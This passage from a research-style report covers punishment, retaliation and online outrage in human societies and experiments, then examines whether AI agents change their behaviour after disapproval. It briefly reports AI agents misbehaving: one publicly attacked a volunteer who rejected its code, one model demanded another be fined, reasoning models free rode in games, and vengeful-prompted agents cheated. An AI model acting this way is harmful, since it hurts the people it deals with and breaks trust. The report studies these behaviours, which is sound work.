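The setting made criticism unusually easy because an outsider asked for comments on each person in turn, so no player had to start. The players also knew one another and would go on living together. This gave their remarks more weight than a stranger's score on a screen, and perhaps a more lasting effect when no penalty followed. Every village in Barr and Kinsey's version had the round of comments, so some of the changes in behaviour could also have come from practice.

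### Do bystanders really punish?

Many economists and anthropologists have taken experiments like these as support for a theory called strong reciprocity. It holds that people will accept a loss to punish those who break norms, even when they gain nothing by it, and that this helps explain how large groups cooperate. The philosopher Francesco Guala questioned the second claim in 2012, arguing that people may punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but that this doesn't show that real groups rely on such punishment. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* similarly accepts that people are motivated to punish, but argues that they rarely accept a loss to do so in practice.

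The objection has some force. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, the punisher pays a third of what the target loses and can stay anonymous. Someone who confronts a thief in a village of 200 people has neither advantage.

One of the few records of what people say outside the laboratory comes from the Ju/'hoansi, a foraging people of southern Africa. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), Wiessner analysed 308 conversations to see how people enforced norms, how doing so harmed them and how they limited that harm. Her field notes came from visits to Botswana in 1974 and 1996–97, according to Peaceful Societies, a website about societies with little violence. She found about 3 percent of group punishments ended in violent brawls, so criticism was fairly safe but carried some risk.

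Criticism was common among the Ju/'hoansi, but it had only a limited effect on behaviour, perhaps because competition and jealousy motivated about 30 percent of the gossip. Guala cited Wiessner's observation that people ignored shirkers more often than they rebuked them. By the end of Wiessner's research, rapid social change and alcohol had weakened verbal punishment so much that the group could no longer control offenders. Homicides rose sharply between 1993 and 2003, and Peaceful Societies reports her suggestion that councils with government support might have to deal with offenders instead.

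The most detailed evidence for the sceptics comes from the Mentawai, who grow sago and raise pigs on an island off Sumatra. Singh and Garfield (2022) collected 444 cases of wrongdoing, such as theft, adultery and alleged sorcery, and kept the 302 with reliable details. An offender usually pays the victim a penalty called *tulou*, often worth twice what the victim lost. Singh and Garfield looked for third-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone who is neither the victim nor a close relative of either side, and found no cases.

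Victims and their families made all the demands. In four cases the offender refused to pay and the victim's side seized property, again without help from outsiders. About 17 percent of offences led to no payment at all, which would be surprising if the community were pressing people hard to pay. Third parties mostly acted as mediators. Of the 217 cases with enough information, about half involved a mediator, usually someone from outside both clans.

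Singh and Garfield conclude that the penalties serve mainly to repair relationships between the two sides. Payments were less common within clans, where relationships can survive a quarrel, than between them. Singh and Garfield acknowledge that relatives may simply be less willing to make each other pay.

The Mentawai study relied mostly on asking people about cases in which someone paid or failed to pay, so it was better at detecting payments than verbal disapproval. It could not measure damage to reputations, and it left out cases that ended in some other way, such as a counter-attack. Sharing food is perhaps the most important form of cooperation among the Mentawai, yet people almost never demand payment from someone who fails to share. If anything enforces that norm, it may be the kind of disapproval that the study could not count.

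The Turkana warriors seem to be a counterexample. In 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd argued that third-party punishment was critical to getting men to take part in raids. Singh and Garfield suggest that the two societies differ because the offences differ. The owner of a stolen pig has good reason to pursue the thief. When a warrior hangs back, everyone in the group loses a little, so no one person has a special reason to object. If this is right, bystanders matter more for offences like padded stock listings than for the café's lost deposit.

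### Two replies to the sceptics

Some researchers reply that people make punishment less burdensome by acting together. If everyone waits until others are willing to join in, those who punish end up little worse off than those who don't. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* cites field research in which people coordinated in this way. On this view, punishment may be common even if the lone punishers seen in laboratory experiments are rare.

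A broader survey of the ethnographic record supports that reply. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues analysed 3,961 passages about 60 mostly non-industrial societies, with at least two coders reading each passage. They found third-party punishment in about 94 percent of the societies and punishment by victims in 67 percent. Zachary Garfield, who led the research, had also worked on the Mentawai study, and Molho was a co-author.

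The punishment was mostly collective. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, a whole camp might ridicule or shun an offender. In a preliminary analysis of 1,176 passages about punishment on behalf of the community, 38 percent described formal institutions such as courts and 27 percent described enforcement without them. The rest were unclear or described both.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 94 percent figure. The researchers searched for passages that an archive had filed under topics like offences and social control, and counted a society if at least two passages, which could come from a single anthropologist's book, showed third-party punishment. They defined punishment as anything that left the offender worse off, from execution to ridicule. Anthropologists are also more likely to write down a public beating than a private rebuke.

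How punishment is defined accounts for part of the disagreement. The Mentawai evidence suggests that outsiders can play almost no part in punishment if it means taking something from the offender, but they take part nearly everywhere if it includes ridicule and public condemnation. The wider definition is more relevant here, but Garfield and colleagues did not count verbal sanctions separately, so we can't tell from their data how often bystanders used only words. Third parties also don't always side against the offender. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, in which third parties worked mainly to restore relationships.

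### Who may speak, and how

Societies differ in who has the right to object. Among the Turkana, that right belongs to men close to the offender's age. The Mentawai prefer elders and shamans as mediators, and Singh and Garfield found no case of a woman mediating. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, a husband whose wife has committed adultery may need her relatives' approval before he can have the other man beaten. In Zimbabwe, anyone could comment, but Barr and Kinsey found that criticism from women improved behaviour more than criticism from men.

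Societies also differ in whether the offender is the first to hear the criticism, or hears it at all. One Mentawai man suspected his great-uncle of stealing his pig and selling it back to him. He talked about it openly enough that the great-uncle probably heard. When they met, the man apologised for any rudeness, made the accusation, and asked for a replacement pig rather than a penalty. The great-uncle did not admit the theft, and the man let the matter drop because they were the only two members of their clan in the community.

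Anger is harder to compare, because the only spoken rebuke in Eriksson and colleagues' survey was an angry one. People in a country that rated it poorly might not have objected to a calm one. Some groups do try to limit anger. When a Mentawai man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, about 30 people gathered to hear the two families negotiate. The mediators told them to speak one at a time, without yelling. After an hour, old accusations of sorcery came up and the men started shouting. Onlookers, especially women, urged them to slow down, and the men returned to negotiating within a minute or so.

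The Mentawai, like the Turkana, seem to care about proportion. Mentawai victims demand more when an offender hid the act, meant it or had done it before, and less when the culprit was a child. Even so, an AI agent that writes to strangers in many countries could judge an offence's seriousness correctly and still raise it in the wrong way. Someone would also have to decide whose norms the agent should apply.

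## When does disapproval lead to retaliation or pile-ons?

Criticism can start a quarrel as well as settle one. In the vending-machine test, Opus accused Sol of manipulation, and Sol later demanded that management fine Opus. People also retaliate in experiments where players can fine each other and then respond. Between 25% and 40% of fines bring a fine in return, and fear of retaliation stops many people from enforcing norms at all. When criticism is public, too many people may also join in.

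Most of the evidence on retaliation comes from games in which players can fine each other. A rebuke may provoke people less than a fine does, but they can answer it without spending any money.

### Hitting back

In most of the experiments described so far, players never learned who had fined them, so punishing was fairly safe. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) ran a public goods game in which players who were fined learned who had fined them and had one chance to fine that person back, which economists call counter-punishment. About a quarter of fines led to a fine in return. Players became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no fines.

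His 2004 draft of the same paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gives figures for 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. The table shows their average contributions out of 20 tokens over ten rounds.

| Groups | No fines | Fines, with a chance to hit back | Fines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.6 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Fixed | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |

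The last column comes from separate groups, which gave 6.9 and 6.4 tokens even without fines, so the table exaggerates the damage somewhat. But the trend over time also suggests damage. In fixed groups that could hit back, contributions fell from about 12 tokens to 2.7 by the tenth round, when fixed groups with fines only were still giving 12.5.

Players in fixed groups retaliated after 30 percent of fines, and about two fifths of the retaliatory fines were larger than the original. Fines were also much less effective. Only 30 percent of players in fixed groups gave more after a fine, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where nobody could retaliate. One student spent 77 points fining the rest of the group, but they did not cooperate more.

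These rules allowed only one reply per round, and players got new labels each round so that they couldn't carry on a grudge. For *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (2011), Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann let players keep retaliating from one round to the next. Players saw the risk of a feud and punished much less, and cooperation fell below the level in groups where nobody could retaliate. A group can therefore look peaceful because its members are afraid to object. More time doesn't seem to solve the problem. *In the long run we are all dead* (2015), by Engelmann and Nikiforakis, describes a longer game in which fines made groups richer when nobody could retaliate but showed no sign of doing so when people could.

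Outside the laboratory, fear of retaliation may protect the worst offenders. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (2016), by Loukas Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach, reports a field experiment in which strangers punished serious violations no more than minor ones, and worried more about the offender's reaction when the violation was serious.

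### When punishment survives

Cooperation doesn't always collapse when people can retaliate against punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had 336 students in York play 15 rounds of a public goods game, some alone and some in teams of three that chatted for a minute before each decision. Contributions were somewhat higher with fines and counter-fines than without either, but the difference could be due to chance. Teams behaved much like individuals and, judging by their chat logs, retaliated mainly out of emotion, even after a minute of discussion.

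Players also retaliated about as hard against people who had fined a low contributor as against people who had fined a high one, so being in the right did not reliably protect punishers. Who does the punishing matters more. Manu Munoz and Nikiforakis compared identical fines from a victim and from an unaffected third party in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (2023). Fines from the victim were 66 percent more likely to provoke retaliation, apparently because people suspect victims of wanting revenge. By this logic, the wholesaler's agent might take criticism better from another buyer than from the café that lost its deposit. But Balafoutas, Kristoffel Grechenig and Nikiforakis found, in *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014), that many people retaliate against third parties too, and that the threat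 makes third parties much less willing to punish.

*The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment* (Hopfensitz and Reuben, 2009) provides the clearest case of cooperation surviving retaliation. Its game has two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann starts with 150 points and Ben with 100. Ann can send Ben 50 points, which the experimenters multiply by six. Ben then returns 150 points, 50 or nothing. If he returns 50, Ann has 150 points and Ben has 350. Ann can then punish Ben, and each point she spends takes four from him. Ben can retaliate at the same rate, then Ann can punish again, and so on until one of them stops or has nothing left.

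In this version, 136 students played twice, with a different partner each time. Players in Ann's role punished about two thirds of low returns. Players in Ben's role retaliated 40 percent of the time, and more than half of the Anns who then had the chance to punish again did so. Yet only 19 percent of the Anns who got a low return in the first game refused to send anything in the second. In a version without punishment, 67 percent refused, though only 26 students played it.

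Players may have kept punishing because it cost them little. Ann lost 0.25 points for each point she took from Ben, or about 0.40 when Hopfensitz and Reuben included her losses from retaliation. They warn that a higher cost could make cooperation fail, as it did in Nikiforakis's game. Even at this low cost, punishment didn't make the players richer overall.

### Anger, guilt and shame

Before each decision, the students rated how angry, guilty or ashamed they felt. Players in Ben's role got angry when Ann punished them, even if they had returned very little. Angry players who felt no guilt retaliated more often than angry players who felt some. Shame gave similar results, but guilt and shame were too closely correlated for the experiment to separate their effects.

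Guilt was also associated with better behaviour later. Players who felt guilty after a punishment returned 50 points more on average in the next game, while those who felt no guilt returned 9 points less, although this difference could be due to chance.

Players who had returned little felt about equally guilty whether or not Ann punished them, so their guilt apparently came from what they had done, not from being punished. Punishment only added anger. If criticism works the same way, it will help with people who already feel they did wrong and mostly annoy the rest. A rebuke that explains what was wrong might do better, but this experiment did not test explanations.

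Whether disapproval causes guilt or shame may matter too. Hopfensitz and Reuben cite psychological research that links guilt to an act and to making amends, and shame to a low view of oneself and to avoiding other people. This suggests that criticizing the act ("that listing was false") is safer than criticizing the person ("you are a liar").

Anger also leads people to punish excessively. When Ben returned 50 points, taking 100 from him was enough to leave him no better off than if he had split the gains equally. Of the players who punished him in this situation, 81 percent took more than 100.

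When people can't retaliate, the unpleasant feelings seem to make them cooperate more. In *Emotions, Sanctions and Cooperation*, Joffily, Masclet and colleagues (2014) measured sweat on the skin of 48 students in Lyon and asked how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Players who felt worse after an anonymous fine raised their contributions more in the next round. Perhaps people respond to discomfort by behaving better when they have no one to direct it at, although the two experiments used different games and measured different feelings.

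### How an audience rewards outrage

Targets can also retaliate in public, as an AI agent did when it published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for the plotting library matplotlib. When criticism is public, the chance of winning other people's approval also gives critics a reason to speak that is unrelated to the offender.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. The increase is small, and tweets alone can't show that the likes and shares caused it.

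The researchers therefore also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. When outrage brought more likes, they learned to choose it more often. They also copied what they had seen, so people whose feed was mostly outraged tended to start with outrage, and likes then influenced their choices less. Because of the incentive, the experiments show that people can learn to express outrage from likes, but not how much they care about likes in ordinary life.

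Outrage also spreads further than calmer language. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier analysis of Twitter in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected reposts by about 20 percent. According to Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, reading too much outrage into individual posts leads people to overestimate the group's outrage and to think that hostile language is more normal than it is. Carriere (2026) reanalysed their data in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* and found that some observations had been entered twice, but the results held after he corrected the mistake. His reanalysis checks the original calculations without adding a new experiment.

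The attention that outrage attracts may achieve little. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of more than a million posts that linked to petitions. Outraged posts were more likely to go viral, but they were not associated with more signatures.

### Why many fair criticisms look like bullying

If one person replies to a racist post and calls it shameful, most onlookers will probably approve. But they may start to feel sorry for the offender if hundreds of people write the same thing, even though no single reply is harsher than the first.

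In six studies with more than 3,300 people, the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed participants offensive posts with angry replies and asked them to judge one of the people replying. Participants thought worse of the same person, for the same words, when many others had also replied, because they felt more sympathy for the offender (Association for Psychological Science, *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral*). In 2018, Sawaoka and Monin called this the paradox of viral outrage. Participants had less sympathy for a white supremacist than for other offenders, but still saw the mass of replies as bullying (Stanford News, 2018).

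An essay in The New York Times (2018) compares people who shame others online to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers", who each add too little pain for the victim to notice but together cause agony. A critic who asks only whether their own message is fair will miss this harm, because it depends on how many others are writing.

The British Psychological Society describes seven later studies by Sawaoka and Monin, with 3,406 people. As outrage grew, observers thought it more normal to condemn the offender, but they also thought the outrage excessive and felt more sympathy for the offender. Sawaoka, in *Can Online Viral Outrage Change Hearts and Minds*, suggests that mass outrage may therefore persuade people less. These studies measured onlookers' opinions, so they can't show whether offenders behave better or worse after a pile-on.

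### A simple model of escalation

*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* describes how a pile-on could grow. A small group condemns someone, others see this and join in, and the larger group attracts more attention.

Suppose that each condemnation draws *m* further ones on average. The first message draws *m* replies, each of those draws *m* more, and so on. If *T* is the expected total, then *T* = 1 + *m* × *T*, because each reply starts a chain just like the original one. When *m* is below 1, this gives:

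*T* = 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.5, one condemnation leads to a total of 2, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...). With *m* = 0.9, the total is 10.

| *m* | Average size of the tenth wave | Total after ten waves | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18.5 | no limit |

At *m* = 1, each wave is on average as large as the one before, so each adds another message to the expected total, which grows without limit. Above 1, the waves themselves get larger on average. These are only averages, and many individual chains would still die out early while a few became enormous.

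Small changes in *m* affect the total most when *m* is close to 1. If likes made people 2 percent more willing to join in, *m* would rise from 0.5 to 0.51 and the total from 2 to 2.04. The same 2 percent increase would raise *m* from 0.9 to 0.918 and the total from 10 to 12.2.

The model also helps explain why an audience is dangerous. In a private quarrel where each attack can draw only one reply, *m* cannot exceed 1. In Hopfensitz and Reuben's game, 40 percent of punishments drew retaliation, and about 56 percent of retaliations drew further punishment. If those rates continued, each first punishment would lead to an average of about 1.8 attacks, counting the first punishment. In public, *m* can be far higher because one message can draw a hundred replies.

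In real disputes, *m* changes over time. Fewer people are left to join in, and those who have already commented may lose interest. An apology may calm people down, and a defiant answer may bring them back. Some onlookers defend the offender, as the sympathy in Sawaoka and Monin's studies suggests they might, and moderators can close the discussion. A platform can also show the dispute to more people, or someone with a million followers can repost it. The model counts messages but doesn't measure their harshness, so ten mild corrections count as equally bad as ten threats.

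### What makes escalation likelier?

The best evidence concerns disputed norms. In *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012), Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening used a public goods game in which some players gained more from the pot than others, so players could reasonably disagree about how much each person owed. Fines were much more likely to start a feud than when everyone gained equally. The threat of feuds kept people cooperating, but the feuds used up everything the group gained from cooperation. An agent that criticises strangers in other countries will often be enforcing a disputed norm too.

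There is good evidence that an audience encourages outrage and can make fair criticism look excessive. It is less clear how much an audience makes offenders retaliate, because the studies of retaliation had no onlookers.

People blame anonymity for aggression more than the evidence supports. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. Petition commenters may be unusually proud of their views, so this might not hold elsewhere. Anonymity also makes it harder to retaliate against the right person, although it doesn't seem to have prevented revenge in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment.

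Experiments give little support to the intuition that equals would fight longer than unequal parties, where the weaker side has more to fear. In *Asymmetric enforcement of cooperation in a social dilemma* (2010), Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found that groups cooperated about equally well whether or not some players could punish more heavily than others. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Punishing a partner brought no more cooperation than cooperating did, and weak players were as likely as strong ones to retaliate against a strong partner.

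## Do AI agents change their behaviour when others disapprove?

Criticism bothers most people, at least at first, but we can't assume that it bothers software. Simple learning agents do change their behaviour after disapproval, but only because their programmers attached a penalty to it. Language-model agents respond to penalties in some cases but not others. They often concede a point when they read criticism, but there is very little evidence on whether criticism alone changes what they do next.

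### What can a rebuke act on?

Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that a sanction changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts as though it has something at stake that others can affect. For a person, this might be money or standing in the group, while for an AI agent it depends on the agent's design.

Disapproval has its most lasting effect during training. Developers have people compare a language model's answers, then reward the model for giving the kind of answer those people prefer. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, so it affects every later conversation. Developers normally stop changing the parameters before they release a model, so a rebuke from the café's agent won't alter them unless a developer later uses the exchange for training.

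Until then, the rebuke is just text in the model's context, meaning everything the model reads before it writes its next message. It may affect the rest of the conversation, but nothing after that. The model's response depends partly on its instructions. If they tell it to earn as many points as possible, a fine matters. A model can also act as though approval matters, because it was trained on text by people who cared about approval. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake.

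Some agents also keep notes, which they reload in later conversations. If the wholesaler's agent writes down that buyers object to false stock listings, the rebuke can protect next week's customers. An agent that keeps no notes can't learn from one customer's criticism before it meets the next, though it also can't get used to harmless criticism, as people did over 40 rounds.

A programmer can also build in a penalty that works like guilt and applies when the agent breaks a norm, even if nobody else punishes it.

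### Penalties for learning agents

Before most agents were built on language models, researchers studied norms with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Vinitsky and colleagues, who treat disapproval as equivalent to punishment, placed such agents in a game where they plant and eat berries. The berries come in three colours, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone eats more if they all plant the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries, and the other half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each does best by leaving the planting to others.

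Agents show disapproval by zapping each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. All zaps are public, and each agent uses the record to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It gets a bonus for zapping agents that behave that way and a penalty twice as large for any other zap.

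Groups of these agents agreed on a colour more often than groups of ordinary learning agents, and ate more. They zapped each other about as often as the ordinary agents did, so the improvement came from aiming the zaps better. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those who did not, the rest learned to do the same.

The norms were also fragile. Unless the researchers stopped the agents from updating their predictions after a fixed time, the group's earnings rose and then fell again. This may be because once a behaviour disappears, the agents see no new examples of anyone zapping it and forget that they used to zap it.

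*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) came closer to testing words than work using a beam that freezes its target, which is a penalty, however mild. It simulated a pandemic with 100 learning agents, 30 of them infected at the start, who moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm was that infected agents should stay out of public places. A healthy agent who met an offender could force it into quarantine, warn it that quarantine might follow, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. The table shows the outcomes for different societies as percentages of agents.

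| How agents react to offenders | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 46 | 41 | 82 |
| Quarantine only | 78 | 20 | 37 |
| Quarantine and warnings | 76 | 21 | 35 |
| Quarantine and hints | 98 | 2 | 94 |

In the society with quarantine only, agents imposed quarantine 38 percent of the time. In the society with warnings, they imposed it 20 percent of the time and gave a warning another 18 percent. Warnings thus replaced nearly half of the quarantines, with almost the same results.

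But the program treated warnings and hints as smaller penalties, counting a warning as half a quarantine and a hint as 30 percent of one, so the agents did not have to interpret any words. The researchers also assumed that all messages were honest and kept those weights fixed, so an agent could never discover that a warning was empty. The comparison can't show that a cold manner works better than a plain warning, even though hints look far better in the table, because agents in the society with hints also received an internal penalty for breaking the norm and those in the society with warnings did not.

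### Guilt as a built-in cost

That internal penalty may be useful in itself. *Noe* (2021) describes agents that lose a point of internal reward when they break a norm about queueing. They learned the norm faster than agents that faced only sanctions, but unlike those agents, they also considered possible consequences.

However, an agent that punishes itself is easy to exploit. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each per round when both cooperate and 1 each when neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. An agent with unconditional guilt loses a point after a selfish move and goes back to cooperating. Against a partner that stays selfish, it will earn nothing round after round while the partner earns 5. In a population where agents copy whoever does well, this kind of guilt should soon die out.

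A 2025 model by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues suggests a way to avoid this problem. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes how 900 simple agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, using one of six strategies, and could copy neighbours who scored well. In the most successful strategy, an agent gave up points after a selfish move until it cooperated again, but only if it learned that its partner also gave up points for selfish moves. With the figures above, two such agents would lose points for a while and then earn 3 points a round. Against a partner without guilt, such an agent would keep making selfish moves and earn 1. This strategy often became dominant, especially when guilt took away few points and agents interacted only with their neighbours, and most interactions became cooperative.

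*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023), a preprint on the same model, found that only this conditional guilt survived when any agent could meet any other. In some networks, unconditional guilt survived too, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them from exploitation.

No agent in this model criticises another, so the model shows that a built-in penalty can survive in a population, not that criticism would trigger one. The researchers also did not simulate how guilt might first arise. The result requires agents to see that others really incur the penalty. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has studied the evolution of guilt and was not involved in the research, told Science News that for a present-day chatbot "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". A refund would be more convincing than an apology, because the wholesaler's agent could apologise to every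 buyer and never correct its stock page.

### Language models that can fine each other

Language-model agents usually have no programmed penalty of this kind, so researchers have mostly tested them with fines and rewards in games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), sets of seven agents, all running the same model, played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or use to reward or fine each other. Each token used this way gave another member one token or took away three. Agents saw the last five rounds but could not talk to each other.

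The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table also includes people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Free riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Fines per reward | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | near 0% in the final rounds |
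| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

OpenAI's o1 models were free riders more than half the time, even though they could have joined a group that punished free riding. The paper's title attributes this to reasoning, which overstates the result. OpenAI's o3-mini is also a reasoning model, but at low and medium effort it rarely or never free rode, and mostly contributed a moderate amount whatever the others did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

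The threat of fines also seems to have affected o1-mini, which mostly stayed in the group where nobody could fine it. It once explained its choice to contribute nothing by saying there was "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". People in the earlier experiment moved into the group with sanctions. Because the agents chose their own group, the results can't show how much the threat of a fine changed anyone's contribution.

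Every model preferred rewards to fines, unlike people, who fined more than they rewarded. The giver of a reward loses exactly what the recipient gains, so rewards leave the group no better off. Contributors may still have learned from the rewards that others approved.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared the same models with and without fines, using the rules of Herrmann and colleagues' experiment and six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fines raise people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but they lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

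Teo's explanation is that the models don't adjust as they play. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps they think ahead about what others will do. According to Teo, a model plays at a level that suits the type of game and stays there. Without fines, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly. If an agent hardly reacts to earlier rounds, fines can't change its behaviour much.

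Unlike the people who feuded, the models hardly retaliated. Those that lost more tokens to fines in one round did not fine others noticeably more in the next. This probably has the same cause as their failure to improve, which makes it less reassuring. Three of the six models fined high contributors more than low ones, and two of these did so from the first round, when they had no earlier fines to avenge. The largest model fined low contributors more, as people in most places do. Teo considers these patterns unstable. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to fine, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

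Models also differ in how much they punish. Anagnou and Salge summarise an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes with the donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver loses. Twelve agents running the same model played 12 rounds, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written. The higher-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o, while groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could give up resources to punish each other, Claude punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini punished too much and lost resources.

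In another experiment, by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents began to punish those who didn't punish cheats, which is one proposed solution to second-order free riding. But when the researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished anyone who tried to stop the cheating.

Language models' training data includes text about games like these, so the models may be reproducing familiar strategies instead of reacting to the other players. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents harvested a shared resource, could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, learned how their more successful peers behaved, and voted each round on a norm written in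 plain language. They report that punishment and learning from peers can produce cooperation in several models, though some sustained it much better than others. Because the agents had both, it is hard to tell how much punishment contributed.

### Criticism on a forum for agents

In all of these games, disapproval took something away. On Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, disapproval mostly consists of agents telling each other that they are wrong. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents responded to this criticism. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, collected about 10.7 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026.

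The researchers matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities where people discuss similar subjects. The philosophy and "today I learned" communities had the same names on both sites. The others were looser matches, such as Moltbook's AI community with Reddit's science community. To keep a few busy agents from dominating the results, they left out communities where five authors had written more than half of the replies to other comments. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots could have written many of them.

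A program then searched for replies that disputed an earlier comment or asked for evidence, by looking for phrases such as "source?", "that's wrong" and "disagree". It found about 1,000 of these challenges on Moltbook and 725,000 on Reddit. The researchers checked whether the challenged commenter returned to the discussion, and used two language models to assess whether anyone had clarified, corrected or defended the original point.

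| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that anyone answered | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges with a substantive response, according to GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Challenges with a substantive response, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Authors returned after 39.6 percent of challenges in the first six months of the same Reddit communities, so the gap isn't explained by Moltbook being only weeks old.

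The search for challenges was much less accurate on Moltbook. In a sample that GPT-5.4 checked, it judged 66 percent of the supposed challenges on Reddit to be genuine, but only 22 percent of those on Moltbook. An agent has no reason to return to answer a challenge that nobody made. If every author who returned was answering a genuine challenge, the return rates would be about 62 percent on Reddit and 5 percent on Moltbook. People would then be about 11 times as likely as agents to return, not 34 times, which is still a very large gap.

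Criticism also explains little of the gap between Reddit and Moltbook. On Reddit, authors returned after 43.5 percent of challenges and 37.4 percent of ordinary replies at a similar point in the same discussion, a difference of only about six percentage points. On Moltbook, the agents hardly ever returned after either kind of reply.

The few agents that replied to challenges sometimes gave good answers. In a sample of 100 clearer challenges, nine received any further comment, and the original author replied in eight of those cases. Both judges agreed that four of the eight authors addressed the substance of the challenge, for example by conceding a point and restating the argument. Others made a joke, or praised the critic and promoted themselves.

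The researchers also looked for changes in later comments, which is closer to the aim of norm enforcement. They compared 234 agents that had been challenged with 234 similar agents that had not, and found no clear difference in how cautiously they wrote, how often they challenged others, or how long their comments were. These measures of conduct are crude. Human Reddit users wrote more cautiously after a challenge, but the researchers found shifts at least as large around an arbitrary earlier date, so the challenge may not have been the cause.

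### What happens when an agent sees the criticism?

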